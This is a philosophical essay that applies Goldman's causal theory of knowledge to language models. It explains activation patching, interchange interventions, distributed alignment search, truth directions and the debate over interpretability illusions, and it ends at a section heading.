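The demand is hard to state exactly. Nobody can retrace every physical detail of a chain, so Goldman asks believers to reconstruct only the important links, and he admits that he has no general criterion of importance. Inferences also need background beliefs, such as beliefs about how lava forms. Goldman requires these to be true and suggests that the person may also have to know them. In that case, as *An Application in Epistemology* points out, people must learn some background facts through perception or in a way that the theory doesn't cover, or nobody could know anything by inference.

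### The fifth table leg

Much of Goldman's language suggests production. In the lava case he asks for a "continuous causal chain" between the eruption and the belief. In a footnote he says he will call an event or state a cause if, together with others, it "leads to" or "results in" another. Neither phrase refers to what would have happened otherwise.

In another footnote, Goldman considers someone who believes that there is a lake in a certain place, for reasons that have nothing to do with the lake, and who later goes there and sees it. He says that the lake then becomes a cause of the belief, even though it did not start it. He compares the lake to a fifth leg fitted flush beneath a table top that already rests securely on four. The fifth leg, he says, is now also a cause of the top's not falling. But the top would stay up without it, so an experimenter who removed that leg would see no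 change. Goldman therefore accepts causes that make no difference to whether the effect occurs.

The lake is a less clear example than the leg, because a person who arrived and found dry land would probably give up the belief. But Goldman calls the lake a cause because it resembles the leg, and this reason doesn't require the belief to depend on the lake. He describes the leg's effect as the top's not falling, which fits production badly because on Hall's account nothing can produce a failure to fall. We can avoid this problem by describing the effect as the top staying in place, which the legs bring about by pushing up on it.

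Not every defender of the theory would agree with Goldman about redundant causes. *A Makeover of the Pure Causal Theory of Knowledge* discusses a father whose faith in his son makes him certain that the son is innocent of a crime. Conclusive proof in court then convinces him too, but his faith would have survived a proof of guilt. The paper concludes that the innocence doesn't cause the father's belief, since he would have believed it regardless, and so he doesn't know that his son is innocent. By the reasoning of Goldman's footnote, the proof helps cause the belief even though it is redundant, so the innocence is a cause too. Anyone who thinks the father doesn't know has a reason to require more than production for knowledge.

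### When the fact and the belief share a cause

In the lava and testimony cases, the fact helps to cause the belief. Goldman calls this Pattern 1. He denies that all knowledge fits this pattern, because people can know things about the future, and a future event cannot cause a present belief. In Pattern 2, the fact and the belief have a common cause.

Suppose that a man intends on Sunday to go downtown on Monday, and tells a friend. The friend concludes that he will go, and on Monday he goes. If anyone ever knows anything about the future, Goldman says, the friend knew this. Let I stand for the man's intention, G for his going and B for the friend's belief:

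$$G = I, \qquad B = I$$

All three have the value 1. The trip did not produce the belief, which existed a day before it. The belief doesn't depend on the trip either. If someone locks the man in his house on Monday morning, G becomes 0, but I and B remain 1, so the friend still holds the belief, though it is now false. Lewis excludes the reply that without the trip there would have been no intention either, because it backtracks from the trip to its cause.

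Pattern 2 also applies to the past. Goldman remembers a fire in his fireplace last night and infers that smoke came out of his chimney. The fire caused both the smoke and his belief, but the smoke did not cause the belief. He would have believed the same thing if the chimney had been blocked. An experimenter who altered only the smoke, or only the trip, would find no effect on the belief, although Goldman counts both beliefs as knowledge.

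In Pattern 2, then, we have to ask how the common cause is related to each of its effects, because Goldman requires both connections. In a variation on the story, the man changes his mind after speaking to his friend, but on Monday kidnappers force him to go downtown at gunpoint. The friend's belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because the man's intention didn't cause the trip.

That variation removes both production and dependence. We can separate them by supposing instead that the man goes as he planned, but kidnappers were waiting to take him downtown if he stayed home. His being downtown no longer depends on his intention, though the intention still produced it in the ordinary way. Goldman's wording implies that the friend knew, and this seems right, since the kidnappers did nothing.

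*An Application in Epistemology* answers, on Goldman's behalf, the objection that common causes make knowledge too easy because the Big Bang is presumably a cause of almost every fact and of everyone's beliefs about it. The paper replies that hardly anyone has reconstructed the important links between the Big Bang and their own beliefs.

### Logical links

General facts raise a different problem. In an example from Keith Lehrer, Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford. He knows that Jones works there and owns one, and he also believes, falsely, that his colleague Brown owns one. Goldman says that Smith knows that someone in the office owns a Ford, because one sound basis for the belief is enough. But Jones's car is what affected Smith, and it is odd to say that the general fact did too. Goldman therefore adds a rule that anything logically related to a cause of something is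 also a cause of it. With this rule, people can also know that all men are mortal after seeing some of them die, because the general fact is logically related to each death.

These links are neither production nor dependence. No series of events leads from Jones's owning a Ford to someone's owning one. Lewis's definition doesn't apply either, because it requires distinct events, and the fact that someone owns a Ford isn't distinct from the fact that Jones does. An experimenter also couldn't change whether someone in the office owns a Ford without changing whether some particular person there owns one.

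*An Application in Epistemology* shows that the rule is also too permissive. Someone drops a piece of chalk and it breaks. The dropping is logically related to the compound fact that the person dropped the chalk and there are infinitely many prime numbers. Under Goldman's rule, this compound fact is a cause of the breakage. The handout proposes replacing logical relations with grounding, the relation between a fact and whatever it holds in virtue of. Jones's working in the office and owning a Ford ground the fact that someone there owns one, and they also cause Smith's belief. The case then fits Pattern 2, except that a ground replaces one of the causes. This seems a better theory than Goldman's, but it is no longer purely causal.

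### Knowing that something is absent

People also know negative facts. Goldman's paper contains no case in which someone learns by looking that a thing is absent, but such cases are a good test of the production reading. Suppose a woman looks at a bare table in good light and comes to believe that there is no vase on it. Her belief depends on the absence of a vase, because if there had been one, she would have seen it. But on Hall's account absences produce nothing, and it was light from the table top that produced her belief. If omissions are not even causes, as Dowe holds in *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, the absence of a vase did not cause her belief, though she surely knows that there is no vase on the table.

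Pattern 2 does not solve the problem. If she had watched someone take the vase away, the removal would have produced her belief but not the vase's absence, because on Hall's account absences are not produced either.

A defender of production could appeal to logical links. The whole surface of the table is visible, and this produces the woman's belief. Because vases are opaque, it also entails that no vase stands between her and the table top, so under Goldman's rule the absence of a vase there counts as a cause. This reply may work for the table, though the rule is too permissive. It is less promising when people learn something from silence. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* quotes an example from the philosopher Andy Clark. You arrange for your friend Duke to meet your flight in Miami next Wednesday unless you call. You don't call, and he comes. If you would certainly have called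 about any change, Duke seems to know that your plans have stayed the same. His belief depends on your plans, because a change would have led to a call, but nothing passed from you to him after you made the arrangement.

*Perception as Controlled Hallucination* uses this example to argue for production, at least for perception. According to the theory of predictive processing, the higher stages of the visual system predict what the lower stages will receive, and the lower stages send a signal up only when a prediction is wrong. When a prediction is correct, no signal goes up, so on a production account the higher stages have no causal connection with the object. The paper concludes that, if predictive processing is correct, much of what we take for seeing is hallucination that happens to be accurate.

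Goldman bases perceptual knowledge on a causal theory of perception, so if he meant production, and if brains work in this way, people would also lack much of the perceptual knowledge they seem to have. That is a lot to give up because of how the brain saves on signals. Goldman's method lets him avoid this conclusion, because he counts as seeing whatever process normally takes place when we say that people see things, even if that process turns out to include missing signals. He also speaks of facts as causes, which suits dependence better, since Hall allows dependence to hold between facts of any kind, including negative ones, but reserves production for events.

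Neither production nor simple dependence can therefore be the whole of Goldman's "causal connection". The missing vase produces nothing, even if it is a cause, so if we relied on production alone we would have to deny that the woman knows the table is bare, or explain her knowledge through logical links. Relying on simple dependence alone would mean denying that the fifth leg is a cause, since the effect does not depend on it.

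### Objections and defences

The theory has few supporters today. Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, dropped the need for a causal connection between fact and belief and instead required a reliable process of forming beliefs. Sullivan (1994), in *Goldman's early causal theory of knowledge*, argued that the original theory could withstand many of the objections to it, including some of Goldman's own.

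Stalkfleet's *Gettiering Goldman* (2011) builds an objection on the kidnapping. In its example, Jack e-mails Renee on Saturday that he will be downtown on Sunday. Terrorists who plan to kidnap the president there intercept the message. They fear that Jack will interfere, so they seize him and take him to their base, which is also downtown. Jack's intention causes both Renee's belief and his being downtown, but she doesn't know that he will be there.

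Goldman could reply that Renee has reconstructed the chain wrongly, since she expects Jack to go of his own accord. Stalkfleet anticipates this and changes the ending so that Jack escapes and has lunch downtown as he had planned. Renee now seems to have known that he would be there, though she is still wrong about how he would get there. Goldman would have to say that her mistake concerns an important link in the first story and an unimportant one in the second. That may be true, but without a criterion of importance, he can say so only because he has already decided which story she has knowledge in.

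Stalkfleet also describes a respected analyst who predicts, on good evidence, that a stock will rise by $100. Traders hear the prediction and buy, and nothing else makes the price rise, so the analyst's belief causes the fact. Stalkfleet considers requiring that the belief and the fact would still have had a causal connection if the analyst had kept quiet and done nothing. He is unhappy with this requirement because it is hard to find out what would have happened. But Goldman had already claimed to offer only the conditions for knowledge, not a method of discovering whether someone meets them.

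Some defenders have rebuilt the theory with newer accounts of causation. *A Makeover of the Pure Causal Theory of Knowledge* uses Hitchcock's structural equations on a case from Robert Nozick. Betty is ill in bed. Her young relative Ann Marie visits, and Betty sees that she is alive. If Ann Marie had died, the family would have lied to spare Betty. In a shortened form of the paper's equations, A stands for Ann Marie's being alive, V for Betty's seeing her, R for the family's lying and B for Betty's belief:

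$$V = A, \qquad R = \neg A, \qquad B = V \vee R$$

If we set A to 0, R becomes 1 and Betty still believes that Ann Marie is alive, so her belief doesn't depend on the fact. But if we set A to 0 and hold R at its actual value of 0, B becomes 0. The fact is then a cause of the belief on Hitchcock's method, which supports the natural judgement that Betty knows. Beckers and Vennekens's definition gives the opposite result, because Ann Marie's death would also have produced the belief. So whether Betty can know, on the causal theory, depends on which definition of causation the theory uses.

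De Grefte and Gebharter (2021), in *The causal theory of knowledge revisited*, use Woodward's interventions. They keep both of Goldman's patterns, in which the fact is either an actual cause of the belief or shares a common cause with it. Their test for actual causes resembles Hitchcock's. The fifth table leg is not a cause by this test, because the other four stay in place and still hold up the top. De Grefte and Gebharter acknowledge that their simple definition has problems with redundant causes and refer to Halpern and Pearl for a more sophisticated one.

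Their main addition is that the causation must not be lucky. A cause is lucky, in their sense, if under most small changes in the circumstances something else would have replaced it and had the same effect. For example, Cathy thinks cats are dogs. In a place full of cats, she happens to look at the only dog, a dachshund, and believes there is a dog there. The dachshund caused her belief, but a cat could easily have caused it instead, so on their account she doesn't know there is a dog there. They limit the theory to things that can stand in causal relations, which leaves out the general truths Goldman tried to include through logical links.

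Explanationism, a related theory that replaces causation with explanation, holds that a person knows a fact if and only if the fact explains why the person believes it. In *Consequences of Explanationism*, Davies (2025) argues that this condition is not necessary for knowledge and questions whether it is sufficient. Goldman's Pattern 2 looks like a difficulty for explanationism, since the man's trip on Monday does not seem to explain why his friend expected it on Sunday.

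## What activation patching and interchange interventions do

When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", some part of its internal state must distinguish the Colosseum from other landmarks, or the model would name the same city for all of them. Activation patching is a method for finding that part. If the model has anything like a belief that the Colosseum is in Rome, that part is the obvious candidate, so applying Goldman's theory to a model requires knowing what a successful patch establishes.

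### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with this example. A researcher chooses a second prompt that differs from the first in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the source input, "The Louvre is in", and store one internal state, for example what the feed-forward network in a middle layer adds at the last token of the landmark's name.
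2. Run the model on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".
3. Run the base input again, but overwrite the chosen state with the stored one when the computation reaches it. The later layers then work from the replacement.
4. Read the logit difference again and compare it with the one from step 2.

Researchers usually repeat this for many layers and token positions, one at a time, to see where a replacement changes the answer.

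Ablation, a cruder method, sets a state to zero and removes everything it carried, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two prompts. With the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, patching finds states that represent the language of the text. With two prompts that differ only in "the city of" and "the country of", it finds states that determine which attribute of the Colosseum the model retrieves. Patching misses components that respond to both prompts in the same way. For example, if one prompt asks what Angela Merkel leads and the other asks what Joe Biden leads, it finds components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that make the answer a country.

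### Measuring the effect

Let $Y(x)$ be the logit difference on input $x$, let $M(x)$ be the state of component $M$ on that input, and let $Y(x, m)$ be the logit difference when the model runs on $x$ with the state of $M$ set to $m$. For base input $b$ and source input $s$, the indirect effect of $M$ is

$$Y(b, M(s)) - Y(b)$$

Statisticians call this effect indirect because it is the part of the effect of changing the input that passes through $M$.

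Researchers call the prompt that elicits the behaviour under study "clean" and the other one "corrupted", even if the other is a well-formed prompt such as "The Louvre is in". The following numbers are invented.

| Input | State of M taken from | Logit for "Rome" minus logit for "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum (clean) | Colosseum | 4 |
| Louvre (corrupted) | Louvre | −3 |
| Louvre | Colosseum | 1 |
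| Colosseum | Louvre | −2 |

Changing the whole input changes the logit difference by 7. Putting the clean state into the corrupted run raises it from −3 to 1, an effect of 4. Putting the corrupted state into the clean run lowers it from 4 to −2, an effect of −6. Both patches flip the answer, but $M$ appears to account for 57% of the total change in the first case and 86% in the second.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the gap between two such results is an interaction between $M$ and the rest of the model. With $x$ for the clean input and $x'$ for the corrupted one, the interaction is

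$$Y(x) - Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x, M(x')) + Y(x')$$

which in the example is 4 − 1 + 2 − 3 = 2. It arises because the residual stream carries other components' output past $M$ to the later layers, which combine it with the output of $M$. If the two contributions simply added up, the interaction would be zero and the direction of the patch would not matter. The interaction is also small when the two prompts produce very similar states.

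Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measuring the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. A component's contribution to the logits is easy to compare across runs, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also write that the logit difference measures "to what extent the model knows the correct answer", but this uses "knows" loosely. The logit difference measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another, and it could be just as high if the favoured answer were right by luck.

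### Necessity and sufficiency

Noising means putting a corrupted state into a clean run, and denoising means putting a clean state into a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests whether a state is necessary to maintain the model's behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. They illustrate the difference with two small circuits in which components A and B feed a third component, C. In this version, A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

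| | Output if C = A ∧ B | Output if C = A ∨ B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 |
| Noising A (A = 0, B = 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A (A = 1, B = 0) | 0 | 1 |

Denoising A alone has no effect in the AND circuit, where A is necessary but not sufficient, and noising A alone has no effect in the OR circuit, where A is sufficient but not necessary. The table shows that a patch can leave the output unchanged even when the patched component carries relevant information, as A does in both circuits. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, is too quick to conclude that if a patch has no effect on the output, the relevant information was elsewhere.

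Both results depend on the rest of the run. Noising can show that a state is necessary given one particular replacement, with everything else kept clean. Denoising can show that a state is sufficient given whatever the corrupted prompt still supplies, such as the fact that the sentence is about a location. A component whose state is sufficient also need not perform most of the computation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, but only because the neuron's clean state already reflects what the head did.

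Noising is closer to Lewis's question of what would have happened without the cause, because it starts from the run in which the model gave the answer and changes one thing. Denoising starts from a run in which the model gave a different answer, so it can show that a state would make a difference there even if the original answer did not depend on it, as with A in the OR circuit.

### Testing a proposed algorithm

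Patching can locate a state that affects the model's output without showing what the model computes with it. An interchange intervention uses the same operation to test a proposed algorithm. The researcher specifies which part of the network holds each of the algorithm's variables, then checks whether swapping that part's state changes the output as swapping the variable's value would in the algorithm.

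Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained small networks on a suitable task. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the right output is "true" if both pairs (w, x and y, z) consist of equal objects or neither does. One algorithm for this has a single intermediate variable V, which records whether the first pair is equal:

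$$V = (w = x), \qquad O = \big(V \leftrightarrow (y = z)\big)$$

The symbol ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. Take (A, A, B, B) as the base input and (A, B, C, D) as the source input. The correct output is "true" for both, but V is true for the base and false for the source. If V takes its source value while the algorithm runs on the base, V is false and y = z is still true, so the output is "false". The researcher then runs the network on the base, with the neurons that supposedly hold V set to the values they have on the source. If the proposal is right, the network outputs "false", which it does on neither input alone, so this test is more demanding than checking whether the source's answer carries over.

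Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps, across many pairs of base and source inputs, after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. This includes swaps that should leave the output unchanged. With two equally common outputs, guessing would score about 0.5.

If every swap turns out as predicted, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under the proposed mapping. In general, let $\tau$ translate the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's terms. The algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ is a causal abstraction of the network $\mathcal{N}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that the mapping covers,

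$$\tau(\mathcal{N}_i(x)) = \mathcal{A}_{\tau(i)}(\tau(x))$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a hand-built network for a version of the equality task where every object is 0 or 1. Two of its units compute max(0, w − x) and max(0, x − w). Both are 0 if w and x are equal, and exactly one is 1 if they differ. The mapping therefore counts V as true when the two units have the same value.

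A high accuracy is not very informative if the proposed algorithm contains little detail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) swaps the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction, and reports how often the model then gives the source input's answer. In models with at least 160 million parameters, this happened 92% to 98% of the time at the best layer. But the only intermediate variable in this implicit algorithm is the answer itself, so the result shows where the answer is settled but not how the model arrived at it.

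### Looking in a rotated space

A network need not store a variable in neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues show this with a network that outputs "true" only if its inputs p and q are both 1. It has two hidden units,

$$H_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad H_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q$$

and outputs "true" if $H_1 + H_2$ is greater than 1.8. Suppose we guess that $H_1$ holds p. With p = 0 and q = 1 as the base, $H_2$ is 0.94. With p = 1 and q = 1 as the source, $H_1$ is 0.60. Swapping $H_1$ into the base run gives a sum of 1.54 and the output "false", although changing p to 1 should have made it "true". The guess fails because each unit mixes the two inputs. But if we treat the pair of units as a point in a plane and rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the first new coordinate is exactly p and the second is exactly q. Swapping the first new coordinate and rotating back gives the right output every time.

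In a large network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds one by training. Researchers decide how many dimensions k to allow for the variable, and then replace the base state $h(b)$ with

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P R\, h(s) + (I - P) R\, h(b)\big)$$

where $h(s)$ is the source state, $R$ is the rotation, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. The network's weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only $R$, so that the outputs after the swap match those that the algorithm predicts.

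On the equality task, the search reached 0.99 accuracy for the one-variable algorithm, compared with 0.64 for the best group of neurons found by brute force. When V instead stood for the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 0.5, so the method couldn't make just any algorithm fit these networks. It can fit an algorithm more easily to larger networks. Even in untrained networks that performed at chance, accuracy rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

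Even a perfect score can leave open what a state represents. Geiger and colleagues also studied BERT, an older language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence entails another. They found a set of dimensions that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". But a further search split these dimensions almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the state held the two words and not the relation between them. Likewise, a state that holds "Paris" and "France" need not represent the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

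### The view of causation behind the tests

Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt "a broadly interventionist approach to causal explanation", citing Woodward. They hold that explaining something means identifying its causal difference-makers and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. They also note that interchange interventions on neural networks are sometimes called activation patching.

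Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, build the same view into their formal theory, which defines interventions and causal dependence much as Woodward does. These definitions don't require a connected series of events between cause and effect. So the developers of these methods understand them as tests for dependence. A researcher could use the methods and accept the passage about Woodward, which concerns explanation, and still agree with Hall that production is a second causal relation.

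### The indirect-object circuit

In an influential early use of these methods, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 of them, the logit for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than the logit for the repeated name, and it was the higher of the two in 99.3% of cases.

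Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, so that no name occurred twice. An ordinary patch to a head affects every later component that reads its output, which makes it hard to tell by which route the patch changed the answer. They therefore refined the procedure into path patching, in which the replacement reaches only a chosen target, such as the logits, without passing through other heads. They began at the logits and worked backwards.

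Three heads near the end of the network had a large direct effect in favour of the right name. From the final position, they put most of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. In a separate check, the name was among their five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover heads.

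Without input from earlier heads, the Name Movers would not favour "Mary" over "John". By patching the paths into them, Wang and colleagues found four heads in earlier layers that put about half of their attention on the second "John". These four heads pass on which name is repeated and where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect. When Wang and colleagues replaced this signal with one from the corrupted prompts, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads are called S-Inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject (S) of the sentence. Even earlier heads detect the repetition.

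The whole circuit has 26 heads. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all other heads with averages from the corrupted prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference. They also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When they split the two clauses into separate sentences and inserted "Mary had a good day" between them, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead had no such effect. A successful prediction about new inputs is better evidence than another patch on the old ones. The circuit is still incomplete, because removing certain combinations of heads affected it very differently from the full model, which also has backup heads that take over when the Name Movers are removed.

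Vaidvanathan and colleagues returned to this task and ranked each model's heads by noising and by denoising. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompts swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when they used three unrelated names. With unrelated names in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. Which heads look important can depend heavily on the direction of the patch. The interaction is 1 in the AND circuit above and −1 in the OR circuit. They found a positive interaction for an S-Inhibition head, which makes sense if its signal is useful only in combination with other heads, and a negative one for a Name Mover head with backups.

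### Truth directions

The prompt in the indirect-object task supplies both names, so the model needs no knowledge of the world beyond the text. Experiments on true and false statements bear more directly on what a model knows. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's LLaMA-2-13B a few statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by the unlabelled statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and patched states from that run into the Chicago run. Patches shifted the verdict towards TRUE in three places: at the city's name, around the full stop after the statement, and at the very end of the prompt. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the states around the full stop represent whether the statement is true.

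To test this, they averaged those states over many true statements and over many false ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a vector, a "truth direction". Adding it to the state for a false statement should make the model label that statement TRUE. This is not a patching test in the strict sense, because the new state does not come from another run, but it likewise changes an internal state and reads the output. Marks and Tegmark measured the effect as

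$$\frac{D^-_* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

where $D$ is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. $D^+$ is its value for true statements, $D^-$ its value for false ones, and $D^-_*$ its value for false ones after the shift. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. For shifts in the other direction, the formula exchanges the roles of true and false.

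They took directions from one kind of text and tested them on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. These are some of the results for LLaMA-2-13B:

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| City statements and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| The same statements, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text with no factual content, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 |

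The first two directions classified statements about equally well but had very different effects, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The third row is more troubling because its direction came from text that was neither true nor false, yet it still changed many verdicts. Among the Spanish test statements, true ones were also much more probable as text, with a correlation of 0.95, so part of the effect might come from making a statement seem more probable rather than true.

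Later researchers tightened the design. A large shift may simply disturb the output, so *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how much more a shift changes the probability of correct tokens than that of random tokens. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested whether such directions play a part in inference. They moved the model's representation of a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", along the direction and checked whether its representation of a hypothesis that follows from it, "The children are wet", moved too. They concluded that the directions are among the causes of how the model evaluates the hypothesis, though irrelevant context often influenced the evaluation as well.

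Recent results on answering questions are much weaker than those on labelling statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) separated directions that indicate truth across many subjects from directions that do so only within one. They shifted the states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along each while it answered 1,024 factual questions. Shifts along the specific directions raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one by 0.05 on average, improving the odds by about 5%, while shifts along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The gains were largest where the right answer was already more probable, and Ying and colleagues say that the shifts changed the model's confidence without reliably flipping its answers.

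Two studies from autumn 2026 found no useful effect from intervening on a direction linked to truth or correctness. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a probe on the model Minerva-7B that distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction from the model's states restored the true answer in none of 25 cases where the model had suppressed it, while removing a direction tied to the false answer restored it in 11. The probe had found real information, but that information did not guide the answer. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that shifts of six strengths along a "correctness" direction flipped answers on only 10 of 30 questions, mostly the same five. One question flipped at every strength in both directions, so its answer was probably just unstable.

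The early and recent results may differ partly because the tasks differ. Marks and Tegmark had their model only label statements already in the prompt, and they explicitly excluded question answering. A state can control whether a model labels "Paris is in France" TRUE without being the state that makes it answer "France" when asked where Paris is, so evidence that the label depends on a state is not evidence that the answer does.

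## Whether passing the test shows difference-making

Suppose a researcher patches a state from the Louvre prompt into the Colosseum prompt, and the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris". Then the answer on the Colosseum prompt depends on that state. Few experiments in other sciences support a claim about dependence so directly. The researcher sets the state directly, leaves the weights and everything computed earlier unchanged, and can repeat the run exactly. Woodward's conditions for an intervention, which are hard to meet in drug trials, are therefore fairly easy to meet here.

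The claim also applies only to the output the researcher measured and the contrast they tested. If the patch only lowers the logit difference from 4 to 2, the strength of the model's preference for "Rome" depends on the state, but the answer is "Rome" either way. As with Suzy's coconut cake, the result can also depend on what replaces the cause. A state from "The Pantheon is in" might change nothing, because the Pantheon is in Rome too.

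Researchers usually want to draw the wider conclusion that the model's answer depends on some content, such as the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome. This follows only if the difference in content between the two states changed the answer, and if that difference affects answers on ordinary runs in the same way as it did during the patch. A patch can succeed even if neither condition holds.

### Patches that open an idle pathway

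Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units and returns x:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input through. A researcher can patch any one unit, or a direction that mixes several. For a direction v of length 1, the swap of base and source states from the previous section reduces to

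$$h_{\text{new}} = h(b) + \big(v \cdot h(s) - v \cdot h(b)\big)\,v$$

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the results are:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mix of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The activation along the mixed direction differs between the two inputs only because the first unit's activation does. The patch spreads that difference over both units, which moves the second unit away from 0 and changes the output. Judging only by the output, this patch works as well as one on the third unit, but it uses a pathway that is inactive on every ordinary run.

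Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the two names in the sentence. They searched in two places between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Mover heads: a feed-forward network that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream. The feed-forward network computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its state cannot affect anything later. The researchers measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

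| What they patched | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the "inert" part of the direction is the part that the Name Movers do not use when they compute where to attend. In the feed-forward network, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and replacing the whole state slightly favored the right answer.

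They also tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". But the effect disappeared without the direction's inert part, and patching the network's whole state had very little effect. So a researcher can change a model's answer to a factual question through a state that the model does not ordinarily use to answer it.

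Alternatively, the feed-forward network may contain two real signals about the names that normally cancel out, and the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think it's unlikely, partly because they found such a direction even after replacing the network's weights with random numbers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling any of this an illusion. They apply the test for inert parts to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the input. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an inert part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an active part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the active part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test wrongly rejects the third unit's direction.

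That calculation leaves the active part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is exactly 5. The misleading mix also gives exactly 5 after rescaling, because the small network has only one output and both active parts point the same way. Without rescaling, the mix does better than the third unit, reaching 2.6. So the test cannot identify the misleading direction in this network, and Wu and colleagues are right that it is not a general definition of an illusion. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the active part of a direction can point in 768 independent ways, and the result from patching the whole state does not rely on the test.

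They also question how much the patches achieved. Patching the direction in the feed-forward network reversed the model's preference in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A patch that lowered the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would cut the logit difference by about half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting half the logit difference is a lot for one component, since several usually contribute to an answer. In the factual test, each direction came from training on a single pair of facts, so it may not work for any other pair.

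Both sides accept that setting the direction changes the output, so the narrow claim that the output depends on the direction stands. They disagree about whether we can learn anything about ordinary runs from the direction. The model still preferred the right name when the feed-forward network's whole state was replaced with the state it would have had if the names had been in the other order. Unless something compensated for the change, the order of the names did not affect the answer through that network.

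### States outside the ordinary range

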